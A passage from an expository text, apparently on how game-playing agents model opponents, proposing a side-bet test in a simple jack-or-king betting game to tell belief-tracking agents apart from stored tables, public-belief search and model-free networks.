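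The same kind of test would separate the four bettors. The caller in the earlier example gives the jack a probability of 0.3, so he calls a one-chip bet. If the dealer offers him a small prize for naming the bettor's card, he will say "king", because 0.3 is less than ½. Suppose the bettor can secretly stake a chip on what the caller will say. An agent that models the caller's belief should bet on "king", even though it has only ever seen him call. An agent that follows the rule "he suspects me, so he calls" has no good basis for choosing, and may well bet on "jack".

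A stored table has no row for this decision. A public-belief searcher could handle it once someone added the new rules. It would also choose "king", since its own figure for an informed caller is ¼. It would still choose "king" after a friend convinced this caller that she bluffs with every jack and seldom bets a king, whereas an agent that tracked the caller's beliefs would switch to "jack". Nobody can say in advance what a model-free network would do. If it had trained only on calls and folds, yet staked its chip correctly both before and after the friend's advice, learned habits would not explain its choices well.
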